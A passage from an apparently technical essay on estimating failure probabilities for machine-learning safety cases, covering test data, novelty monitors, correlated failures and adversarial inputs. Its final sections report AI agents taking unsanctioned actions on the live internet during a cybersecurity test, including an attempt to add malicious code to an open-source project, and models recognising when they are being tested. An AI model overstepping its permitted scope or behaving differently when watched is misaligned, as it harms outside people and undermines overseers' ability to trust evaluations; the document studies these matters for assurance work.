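since the network might fail on all of them. A claim of 10⁻⁴ therefore requires u to be below 10⁻⁴, or some separate evidence about how the network handles inputs outside the test set.

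A result that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime work, gives a rough estimate of u. The chance that the next recording shows a new kind of situation is approximately the number of kinds recorded exactly once, divided by the number of recordings. If 30,000 recordings from real use include 12 kinds of situation that occurred only once, u is about 12/30,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is already too high for a claim of 10⁻⁴. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides situations into kinds, and it requires recordings from actual operation.

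### How data can mislead

A change in the proportions is one of several ways test data can mislead. The table lists five and shows how each affects the two defences that developers most often propose.

| What differs between test and use | Can reweighting correct it? | Would a check for unfamiliar inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of input occur in different proportions | Yes, if the developer knows the new proportions | Only by comparing many inputs, since each one looks familiar |
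| New kinds of input appear | No | Possibly |
| The same input now goes with a different target | No | No |
| The sensors or the pre-processing differ | Rarely | Possibly |
| The recorded targets are wrong or disputed | No | No |

The third row is the easiest to overlook. As an engine wears, a given combination of load, speed and fuel may produce a higher temperature than before. The inputs remain in a region with plenty of training data, so neither a novelty check nor the network's error bars would reveal the change. Only comparing the network's predictions with actual values, as Nabney and colleagues recommend, would do so.

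*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) points out that images in an automated car pass through lenses, filters and buffers before they reach the network, and that these may differ between the training set-up and the finished car. The network may then depend on some feature of the training set-up that the car lacks. Questar's developers had a similar problem with EEG recorders that nobody had compared. A developer can test for this directly by recording the same scenes through both sets of equipment.

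If 1 test label in 1,000 is wrong at random, even a perfect network would disagree with about 30 of the labels in a 29,956-demand test and appear to fail it. Experts usually recheck every disagreement, which removes these false failures. But this misses cases where the network and the label agree on the same wrong answer, so the experts should also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

Burton and colleagues caution that a test set is likely to contain the same biases as the training data, because developers usually draw both from the same source. Some critical situations are also too rare or too dangerous to record often. They add that a test set can match the general distribution of inputs and still miss the rare cases that matter most.

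In their case study, Burton and colleagues trained a network to detect pedestrians, including people partly hidden behind street furniture or pushchairs. They trained it on a public collection of street scenes and used 383 test images from Munich. They first looked for feature maps that were active for the lower half of the body. A feature map is a group of hidden units that respond to one pattern across the image. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian and compared the activity. The ten feature maps they list were active for 80% to 85% of the unmasked pedestrians but only 5% to 25% of the masked ones.

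A unit that responds to legs should stop responding when the legs are hidden, so this is not a fault in itself. The figures also measure activity inside the network, not the number of pedestrians it would miss. But the experiment does give developers a reason to treat "legs hidden" as a separate kind of input, with its own row in the weighted sum, which they might never have considered if they looked only at the overall score.

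### Chest X-rays from another hospital

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence on this question because researchers can test a finished classifier at a hospital that played no part in building it, which is called external validation. John Zech and colleagues (2018) did this for pneumonia in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*.

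They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. They trained convolutional networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each network on new patients from the same source and on patients from elsewhere. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

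The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana patients. Networks trained on only one of the two sources also did worse on patients from the other source than on patients from the source they were trained on.

Different rates of pneumonia explain part of this result. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the combined test set. A network could easily learn to do this. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise an image's source were right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

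To test this explanation, they resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources. The network then performed about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the internal score rose but performance in Indiana did not improve. This is good evidence that the network had used the hospital as a clue. The original test set followed the usual rules and contained only patients who were not in the training data, but it still overstated performance because it contained the same clue.

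The size of the drop is uncertain. Indiana had only about 38 images with pneumonia (1.0%), so the 95% confidence interval for the score there is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Software extracted many of the labels from radiologists' reports, so pneumonia may have been labelled differently across the three sources. The AUC also measures ranking, while a safety case needs the number of patients that a system misses at the threshold in use.

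*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) provides that number for a different hospital system. The model warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It is a regression model, not a neural network, but the statistical question is the same. Its developer, Epic, had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis.

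If each patient with sepsis counts as a demand, the probability of failure on demand was 67%, even though the model raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Some of the gap between the two AUC figures may exist because the developer and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. An assessor would want to know which definition matches the harm the alert is supposed to prevent, since neither figure is informative without a definition of sepsis.

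### Bishop's novelty detection

External validation measures performance at one new site, but an installed network may still receive inputs unlike any in its tests. Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* describes such inputs as an important source of errors in routine use and part of the reason industry was slow to adopt neural networks.

A novelty detector has to compare each input with the density of the training data, because an input can be within the range of the data and still be far from every example. A network with one input might have only two training examples, at 0 and 12. An input of 6 is then within the range but far from both examples, while an input of −2 is outside the range but close to one of them. Paven illustrates this by placing a Gaussian of width 3 on each example and averaging the two. The resulting density is about three times as high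 at −2 as at 6, and the network is also likely to be more accurate at −2.

A detector of this kind takes four steps:

1. Fit a model of p(x) to the training inputs. It needs no targets.
2. Choose a threshold, for example the density that 99% of familiar inputs exceed, using inputs that did not help to fit the model.
3. In operation, calculate p(x) for each new input before using the network's output.
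4. If p(x) is below the threshold, reject the output and call a person or a simpler system.

Decision theory gives some justification for the threshold. Treat "familiar" and "novel" as two classes. Nobody has examples of the novel class, so assume that novel inputs are spread evenly over a region of volume V and make up a share π of all inputs. The input is then more likely to be novel when

(1 − π) p(x) < π/V

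or p(x) < π / [(1 − π)V]. The threshold therefore represents a guess about how common novel inputs are and how widely they are spread. Data from familiar conditions cannot confirm either guess. They can only show how many familiar inputs the detector rejects by mistake.

Bishop demonstrated his procedure on a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* explains that such pipelines are difficult to monitor because the fluids can form many configurations, and the same fractions of each fluid can give different gamma-beam readings in different configurations. A configuration missing from the training data is a realistic example of a novel input.

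An RBF network has a simple built-in detector. Paven noted that the software can treat a low response from every hidden unit as a warning. For classifiers, he considered reporting the density of the training data beside each class probability, because networks tend to be overconfident where data are sparse. But he knew of no principled way to convert density into a measure of accuracy. Developers would have to find the conversion by experiment, which he thought might be incompatible with high integrity levels.

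### Why density can mislead with many inputs

A pipeline sensor may supply a dozen numbers, but a camera supplies millions, and in so many dimensions the inputs with the highest density may almost never occur. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent values, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Almost every input lies at a distance of about 100 from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre, about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times higher than at a typical input. If a broken camera sent a uniform grey image, with every value at its average, the image would have the highest possible density and pass a threshold on p(x).

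This can happen with real images too. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that several kinds of density model, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to their training images. A detector can guard against this by rejecting inputs with unusually high densities as well as low ones, but this does not catch every novel input.

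Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the density is 0.02 at a flow rate of 1 and 0.001 at a flow rate of 100. If the developer replaces the flow rate with its natural logarithm, a common pre-processing step, each density is multiplied by the flow rate, and the values become 0.02 and 0.1. The second input, which was the more novel of the two, becomes the more familiar, even though the plant has not changed.

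The part of a large image that matters for safety may also be tiny. A child on a distant crossing might occupy one pixel in 10,000, so the density of the whole image mostly reflects the road, the buildings and the sky.

### Monitors that use the network's internal activity

Developers of image systems now often examine the network's hidden units instead of its raw inputs. One method fits a Gaussian to the activity that each class produces in a given layer, then measures how far a new input's activity is from the nearest Gaussian. *TRIM* (2026) proposes a similar monitor for networks that detect objects in scans from lidar, a laser sensor common on automated vehicles. According to its review of earlier work, the early layers of these networks are more informative than the final ones, because they keep more spatial detail and the scans are sparse.

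Missed objects are the hardest case. *TRIM* points out that a detector can be wrong with high confidence, and that when it misses an object, there may be no candidate detection whose confidence can be checked. A monitor of the hidden units can still raise an alarm because it does not need a detection, but it relies on the unfamiliar object producing unfamiliar activity in those units.

The miss rates of such monitors vary greatly with the kind of novelty. In 2023 Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that compares many detectors on the same data. For a standard classifier that sorts images into 1,000 classes, a good detector told the familiar image from the novel one in about 96% of pairs when the novel image was plainly different, and in about 78% when it resembled the familiar ones. If the detector's scores were Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold that rejected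 5% of familiar images would miss about 20% of the plainly different images and 70% of the similar ones.

The rate at which a monitor misses novel demands multiplies directly into the failure probability. Suppose 1% of demands are novel and the network fails on half of them. Novel demands then contribute 5 × 10⁻³ to the probability of failure per demand. A monitor that misses 20% of them reduces this to 10⁻³, and reaching 10⁻⁴ would require one that misses only 2%. False alarms are also a problem. At one image a second, a monitor that rejects 5% of familiar images raises 180 false alarms an hour.

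A developer can measure a monitor's miss rate by counting misses on novel inputs, and 299 such inputs without a miss would again support an upper limit of 1%. But that limit applies only to novel inputs from the same source as those 299. A monitor tested on snow and fog has no measured miss rate for a lorry carrying a mirror. The monitor's test data may therefore be unrepresentative, just as the network's may be, and the problem is worse for the monitor because the inputs it most needs to catch are those that nobody thought to collect.

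### Restricting where the system operates

One reply is to narrow the claim. An operational design domain is a list of the conditions in which a system may operate, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 30 km/h. Burton and colleagues express the idea as a contract. The system's designers list assumptions A about the inputs and guarantees G about the outputs, and the developer has to show that

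Pr(G holds | A holds) > the required level

For the pedestrian detector, the assumptions might limit how much of a person can be hidden, and the guarantees would cover false negatives and the position of each box. Other engineers then have to show that the assumptions hold on real roads and that the guarantees are enough to keep the whole car safe.

In the shuttle example, if low sun were excluded, the remaining demands would contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of failure. But the shuttle would need a check to detect low sun, and any case the check missed would go to a network that fails 5% of the time in those conditions. If the check misses 5% of low-sun demands, they add 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the SIL 4 band, and almost all of it comes from the demands the check misses. The safety case must also explain what the shuttle does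 when the sun comes out halfway through a journey.

This is probably the most convincing of the replies, because simple instruments can often check the limits of the domain. A light sensor and a clock don't use images, so they are unlikely to fail in the same cases as the network. The weakness is that engineers describe domains in human terms, such as weather and speed, while the network may fail on a pattern that these descriptions leave out. For example, a domain limited to dry daylight still includes many pedestrians whose legs are hidden, and the network may fail to detect them.

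### Introducing the system in stages

A developer can also start with a small, supervised deployment and expand as evidence accumulates. The advantage is that the inputs come from actual operation. If 29,956 demands in one town pass without a failure, the developer can claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for that town at 95% confidence, as long as conditions there stay the same and the supervisors would have noticed any failure.

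The result does not automatically extend to the next town. Suppose 5% of the demands there are of kinds that the first town never produced. To keep their contribution to the overall failure rate below 10⁻⁴, the developer has to show that the network fails on fewer than 1 in 500 of them, which takes about 1,500 such demands without a failure. Collecting that many would take about 30,000 demands in the new town. Staging therefore saves little testing when each step brings in many new situations, and works best when the steps are small enough that most of the old evidence still applies.

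Supervision can also change what the developer measures. If a safety driver brakes whenever an obstacle looks dangerous, the developer doesn't learn whether the system would have braked a moment later. The cautious choice is to count every intervention as a failure unless a replay shows otherwise.

### Monitoring after release

Conditions can still change later, even if the operating domain is restricted or the system is introduced in stages. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calls for monitors that detect shifts in the data as a whole as well as single unusual inputs. It also says a detected shift may be a reason to retrain the network and the detector and to revise the safety case, including the description of the operating domain.

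Shifts in common conditions are easy to detect. If rain rises from 10% to 18% of demands, a sample of 200 demands will contain 36 rainy ones on average instead of 20, a difference of nearly four standard deviations. Monitoring for this shift requires a reliable label for rain, but not a check of whether the network was right.

Changes in the relation between input and target are much harder to catch, because they appear only in the errors. Suppose a worn component raises the failure probability per demand from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The first failure will take 1,000 demands on average, or nearly three years at one demand a day. For a protection system with one demand a year, monitoring failures would be pointless. Operators can detect such changes sooner where they can compare every prediction with a later measurement, because ordinary errors usually drift visibly long before a dangerous error occurs.

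A system's own actions can hide whether its predictions were right. If a network predicts that pressure will climb too high and a valve opens in response, nobody learns whether the pressure would have climbed. In a hospital, a patient who receives antibiotics after an alert may never develop the condition that the alert predicted. The records that can still be used to check predictions are mostly from cases where the system did nothing, so a developer who retrains on them will again have unrepresentative data.

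A safety case that relies on monitoring should therefore state the smallest change the monitoring can detect, how many demands will pass before it detects that change, and how much harm could occur in the meantime. If the network is retrained after a change is detected, the retrained network needs its own evidence, so the safety case must also include a safe way for the operator to run the plant without the network until that evidence exists.

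## Whether failures can be treated as independent draws

A test set can contain the right mixture of inputs and still give the wrong failure probability. The calculations in the earlier sections also assume that each input is an independent draw processed by a fixed function, and this assumption is the third point of disagreement. It is nearly true for a protection system that faces one emergency a year, but much less accurate for a camera that records 30 frames a second. For some newer systems, it is hard to say what a "draw" would be.

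### Successive frames

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in three given consecutive frames would be 0.01³, or 10⁻⁶. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever caused the first miss is probably still there in the next frame. If the detector has a 0.9 probability of missing again after each miss, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 × 10⁻³, 8,100 times higher.

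The gap between the estimates with and without independence widens for longer runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped one. Its tracking software keeps objects in memory between frames, but loses the stopped car after the detector misses it nine consecutive times, and five more misses lead to a crash. The chance that the detector misses the car in 14 given consecutive frames is 10⁻²⁸ if the misses are independent, and 2.5 × 10⁻³ with the persistence assumed above.

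Detector failures seem to persist. Standard tracking models assume that detections are independent between time steps, which *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls unrealistic for complex detectors that update frequently. *TRIM* provides some indirect evidence. Its monitor predicted failures one time step ahead about as well as it recognised current ones, and did only modestly worse up to 1.5 seconds ahead. It could not have done this if failures came and went at random. However, the labels recorded that the detector had missed some object, not which one, so they do not show how long a particular object stays missed.

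When misses persist, each frame also provides less evidence. In the example, a run of misses lasts ten frames on average, so a new run starts about once in 1,000 frames. If misses were independent, 299 frames without a miss would show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. With this much persistence, the same conclusion requires about 2,955 frames without a miss.

Developers can still estimate the risk by working with sequences of errors. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, defines the hazard as such a sequence and relates its probability to the errors in single frames. This relationship can differ between conditions. For example, rain may cause repeated errors in locating an oncoming car, leading to a wrong estimate of its speed and a dangerous left turn. A developer would therefore measure separately how long errors persist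 in rain and in dry weather.

It is simpler to count each encounter with an obstacle as one demand. The frames within an encounter can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the encounters are independent. The sample is much smaller, though. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames but may contain only 20 encounters.

### Redundant channels

Engineers often add a second channel so that one can fail safely. If two networks each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 10⁻⁴ of inputs. Now suppose that both networks are always right on 98% of inputs, and that each fails on half of the remaining 2%, which are hard because of glare or poor contrast. Each network still fails 1% of the time. Even if their failures among the hard inputs are unrelated, they fail together with probability

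0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻³

which is 50 times the figure for independent failures. A third network of the same kind would only halve this, to 2.5 × 10⁻³, whereas independence would give 10⁻⁶.

In general, let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the chances that networks A and B fail on input x. If their failures are unrelated at any given input, then

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the overall failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if the two networks tend to find the same inputs hard. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) traces this explanation to work on conventional software by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985 and by Littlewood and Miller in 1989. The covariance can also be negative, if one channel is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then does better than independence would predict. A camera and a radar are more likely to achieve this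 than two cameras.

Programs developed separately do not necessarily fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without communicating. Three versions never failed in testing. Failures among the other 24 coincided significantly more often than they would have if they were independent, and a few kinds of fault caused most of the shared failures.

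Networks trained on the same data have even more in common. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that two neural networks trained on the same housing data had strongly correlated errors, which also correlated with those of a linear regression. Noise in the recorded targets may explain part of the correlation, since it adds the same error to every model's result.

The problem also affects voting among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

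Redundancy can still be useful. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested voting among programs written by language models and found that it captured less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. In groups of three, all twelve models did better when combined with different models than with more copies of themselves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites another experiment, in which voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. That two-thirds reduction is useful, but moving up one safety integrity level takes a 90% reduction. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also warns that buying models from different vendors is weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping data.

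A tester can avoid assuming independence by running all the channels on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. The failure-free bound then applies to the channels as a single system. The number of tests therefore limits how small a joint failure probability the tester can claim, and multiplying the channels' separate failure probabilities was meant to get below that limit.

### The freight-train assessment

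An obstacle detector for driverless freight trains shows how much can depend on multiplying failure probabilities. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates the detector's hazard rate. The detector has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. The train therefore fails to brake only if all six channels miss the same obstacle.

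Gleirscher and colleagues take 4% as an example of the miss rate for each channel. They did not measure this rate on their own system, but they cite published reports suggesting that no channel of either kind could get below 2% at the time. With independent channels, one module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles, and all three miss 0.0016³. They assume that an obstacle or degraded camera data occurs twice a day, which gives

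(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

against a limit of 10⁻⁷. (For a single module they give 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but their own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The slip does not affect the final figure.)

The result is the product of six miss rates. Its margin is almost 300, but small departures from independence eliminate that margin. The first row below uses the published assumptions, and the others are illustrative.

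| Assumption about misses | Chance that all six channels miss an obstacle | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel misses 4%, independently | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The same, but all six channels also miss 1 obstacle in 100,000 for a shared reason | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5% of obstacles are hard, and each channel misses 80% of those and no others | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

In the bottom row, each channel still misses exactly 4% of obstacles, yet the hazard rate is about 11,000 times the limit. The hazard rate stays within the limit only if fewer than about 1.2 obstacles in a million are invisible to every channel.

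Gleirscher and colleagues recognise the need to check independence. They propose finding the pixels essential to each channel's decision, then testing statistically whether the two sets are independent. If they are not, the developer retrains the network or changes its structure. This is a doubtful substitute for examining the channels' actual misses, because two channels could rely on different parts of a picture and both miss a grey object on grey ballast. The test can also fail to detect a dependence if the sample is small.

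Counting joint misses would be more direct, and for a single module it is practical. Among 10,000 varied obstacle images, two channels would both miss about 16 if they were independent, and about 320 with the hard obstacles in the bottom row. Checking the whole system is much harder, because showing at 95% confidence that all six channels together miss fewer than 1.2 obstacles in a million would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

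Bad weather can also make both channels fail together. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel of a module to detect when fog, snow or a sandstorm has corrupted its images, so that the train stops. That seems reasonable for dense fog, which leaves no visible shapes. Light fog is more worrying because it may hide a distant obstacle while leaving enough shapes visible for both channels to keep operating. The assessment covers only missed obstacles, not how often false alarms would stop the train.

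The calculation is still useful for showing which assumption needs the most evidence. Gleirscher and colleagues found that classification errors dominate the result and faults in sensors and voters hardly affect it. They also acknowledge that the railway standard they used accepts this kind of redundancy only for random hardware faults.

### Controllers that change their own inputs

When a network steers an aircraft, its output partly determines the next image it receives. An error moves the aircraft, which changes the view and therefore the next output. The input density p(x) thus depends on the network, whereas Peleska's freight-train detector does not determine what appears on the track.

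A simplified model shows why the pattern of errors matters here. Let eₜ be the aircraft's distance from the centre line at step t, and nₜ the error in the network's estimate of that distance. A controller corrects a fraction k of the estimated distance at each step:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k(eₜ + nₜ)

Let k be 0.1. If the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 metre, they largely cancel out, and the aircraft's distance from the line has a standard deviation of 0.23 metres. If the network is instead wrong by 1 metre in the same direction every time, the aircraft settles 1 metre off the line. The average squared error on a set of test images is the same in both cases.

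Behaviour can be worse when errors grow with distance from the line. Training images recorded during good driving will include few views of the runway from far off centre. The network will receive such views only after it has made a mistake, when accuracy matters most.

In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues studied a real design of this kind at NASA and Boeing. A camera on the wing feeds a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a simple controller uses both to steer along the runway. They tested it in a flight simulator in runs of up to 1,500 images, and judged each run by the aircraft's greatest distance from the centre line. A run is a better unit than a single image because a poor estimate may do no harm if the next few correct it.

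The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. The success rate stayed high until about 1 p.m., then fell sharply when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. The shadow lasts throughout every run that afternoon, so a hundred of those runs provide a lot of evidence about its effect but very little about other conditions.

He and his colleagues also simulated dirt on the lens by covering a small square of each image. In most positions the square made little difference, but in a few, near the horizon and the front wheel, performance dropped drastically. Dirt that lands at random will usually be harmless, but if it lands in a bad position it stays there, so the errors do not average out over the run.

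The software chooses its next simulations near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs. This approach maps the boundary with relatively few tests, but the share of these tests that fail is not the probability of failure. To estimate that probability, a developer has to weight the map by how often each combination of conditions occurs.

Counting failed runs still gives an estimate of the failure probability per run. If 2,995 independent runs all succeed, with starting positions, weather and times of day sampled as they occur in actual use, the failure probability per run is below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Those runs would contain about 4.5 million images but count as 2,995 demands. The result also depends on how closely the simulator resembles a real runway.

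When a controller is retrained, each version needs its own test runs. Comparing the old and new networks on the same recorded demands is not enough, because the new network would have steered the aircraft to different places and received different images.

### Controllers that learn in operation

Some controllers also change their weights in flight, so the function is not fixed either. In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls after engineers simulated damage, such as a jammed control surface. Such a network has to learn within seconds, and its resulting weights depend on what has just happened to the aircraft. An hour of safe flight is therefore evidence about a series of slightly different networks that may never occur again.

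Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a tool that calculated Bayesian error bars for a controller's network while it was learning. Their approach is close to Aston's, but they used the error bars to monitor the network in operation instead of to calculate a failure rate beforehand. Error bars that stay wide indicate that the network has not settled, but the aircraft can still be unstable when they are narrow, because its stability depends on the whole control loop.

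Although the weights change during flight, the starting weights and the learning rule together form a fixed procedure that an assessor can test. Each complete flight is one trial of that procedure, so the assessor can simulate thousands of flights with randomly chosen damage and count the failures. This works only if the weights return to their starting values before each flight. If they carry over, something the network learns wrongly on one flight can affect the next, and each trial has to cover the aircraft's whole service life.

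### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An average failure rate is the right measure when inputs arise naturally, but not when an attacker searches for inputs that make the network fail. In image recognition, an adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though, to a person, it looks almost the same as one the network classifies correctly. Gleirscher and colleagues describe two similar vehicles standing at a level crossing, of which the network detects only one.

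Suppose a network fails on one in a million of the variations that an attacker could make to an input. This is an excellent rate if the variations occur at random. But an attacker with a copy of the network who tries ten million of them at random has a 99.995% chance of finding a failure, and methods that use the network's calculations to guide the search usually need far fewer attempts. The network will then fail every time it receives the input the attacker found, however low its average failure rate.

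Attacks also break independence between systems. Every vehicle with the same weights will fail on the same input, so an attacker who finds such an input can use it many times. Adding a second network may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others, which exposes every member of an ensemble to the same attack. Redundancy works better if one channel is not a learned model, or uses a sensor that the attacker cannot easily influence.

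Gleirscher and colleagues advise developers to verify that a trained network is free of adversarial examples before starting the statistical tests. Testing can find some of these examples but cannot show that none remain.

A developer can still estimate a range for how vulnerable the network is by drawing scenes at random from operation, defining how much an attacker could change each one, and then attacking them. In a sample of 1,000 scenes, for example, the attack might succeed on 120, and formal proofs might show that no permitted change alters the network's answer on another 700. The remaining 180 would be undecided, so between 12% and 30% of the sample would be vulnerable. Sampling error makes the range slightly wider for scenes in general. A better attack could raise the lower figure, but the upper one holds as long as the proofs are valid and the attacker stays within the defined limits.

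Converting the probability of failure per attack into failures per year requires the number of attacks per year, which the test data do not contain. That number depends on who wants the system to fail, and it may rise sharply after someone publishes a working attack method. A safety case can state the probability of failure given an attack of a defined kind, but any figure for how often attacks occur is a judgement about how people will behave.

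### General-purpose models and agents

The Aston method starts with a joint distribution of inputs and targets. A language model, at least in its initial training, estimates the conditional distribution of the next piece of text given what came before. A safety case needs a different distribution, because text that is likely to come next may be false or harmful. Later stages of training also change the probabilities. Many requests have no single correct target, and the same model may write a poem for one user and administer a server for another.

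An agent is a language model that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. Agents combine the earlier difficulties. Each action changes the agent's next input, an early mistake can affect everything that follows, and outsiders can place misleading text where the agent will read it. Agents also add a new difficulty, because the model may be able to distinguish a test from actual use.

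*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from actual use. Each model classified 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from actual use. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. The identity of the model that had produced a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

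Other work finds signs of the same distinction inside the networks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it examined, a simple linear classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using hidden-unit activity. It also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because its outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

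Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour, and another that found a gap in compliance above 1% in only five of 25 models. These results are reassuring for general purposes, but a gap of just under 1% would still be nearly ten times the maximum probability of failure on demand that SIL 3 allows.

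Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, only about 300 of them provide evidence about situations it does not recognise as tests. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate in those situations is then 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³. The tester also has to assume that the 300 resemble actual use, and usually does not know which ones they are.

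A test can also overstate the risk in real use if the model takes a harmful action because it has concluded that the surroundings are simulated and nobody will be hurt. This does not apply if the model sometimes draws the same conclusion when the surroundings are real.

### Ten runs out of 122

An incident in July 2026 shows how these problems affect a real count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of seven models by giving agents a problem to solve on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

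The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for these counts. AISI did not publish the intervals, which assume that the runs were independent and that each model had a constant probability of such behaviour.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.07% to 15% |
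| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The intervals make it very unlikely that the behaviour was a one-in-a-thousand accident for Mythos 5 in this set-up. But 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of several per cent, so they do not show that the other five models are safe. The bottom row is the least useful because it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model and describes no model that anyone could deploy.

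The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 unsanctioned actions it catalogued formed a few connected behaviours, which arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. If every three Mythos 5 runs carried only as much information as one independent run, the evidence would amount to about 3 failures in 14, with an interval from 5% to 51%. The real degree of dependence is unknown. AISI also stopped all the runs when it discovered the problem, so some that it counted as clean may have been cut short.

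An interval computed from these runs does not account for the difference between this test and ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the problem within its permitted scope. AISI therefore says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the test conditions and the count of nine runs out of 43. The count does show that the behaviour is possible, and a hazard analysis can use that fact without a failure rate.

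In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up by placing eight models in 100 varied simulated scenarios. The share of runs that reached the most serious kind of unsanctioned action ranged from 0% to 60% across models. Varying the scenarios makes this better evidence than repeating one task, and the results show that the behaviour was not limited to the original incident.

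But GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models took fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is real. They also found that some models mostly cited practical obstacles as their reason for not going further, so the rate of unsanctioned actions could rise in a setting with fewer obstacles.

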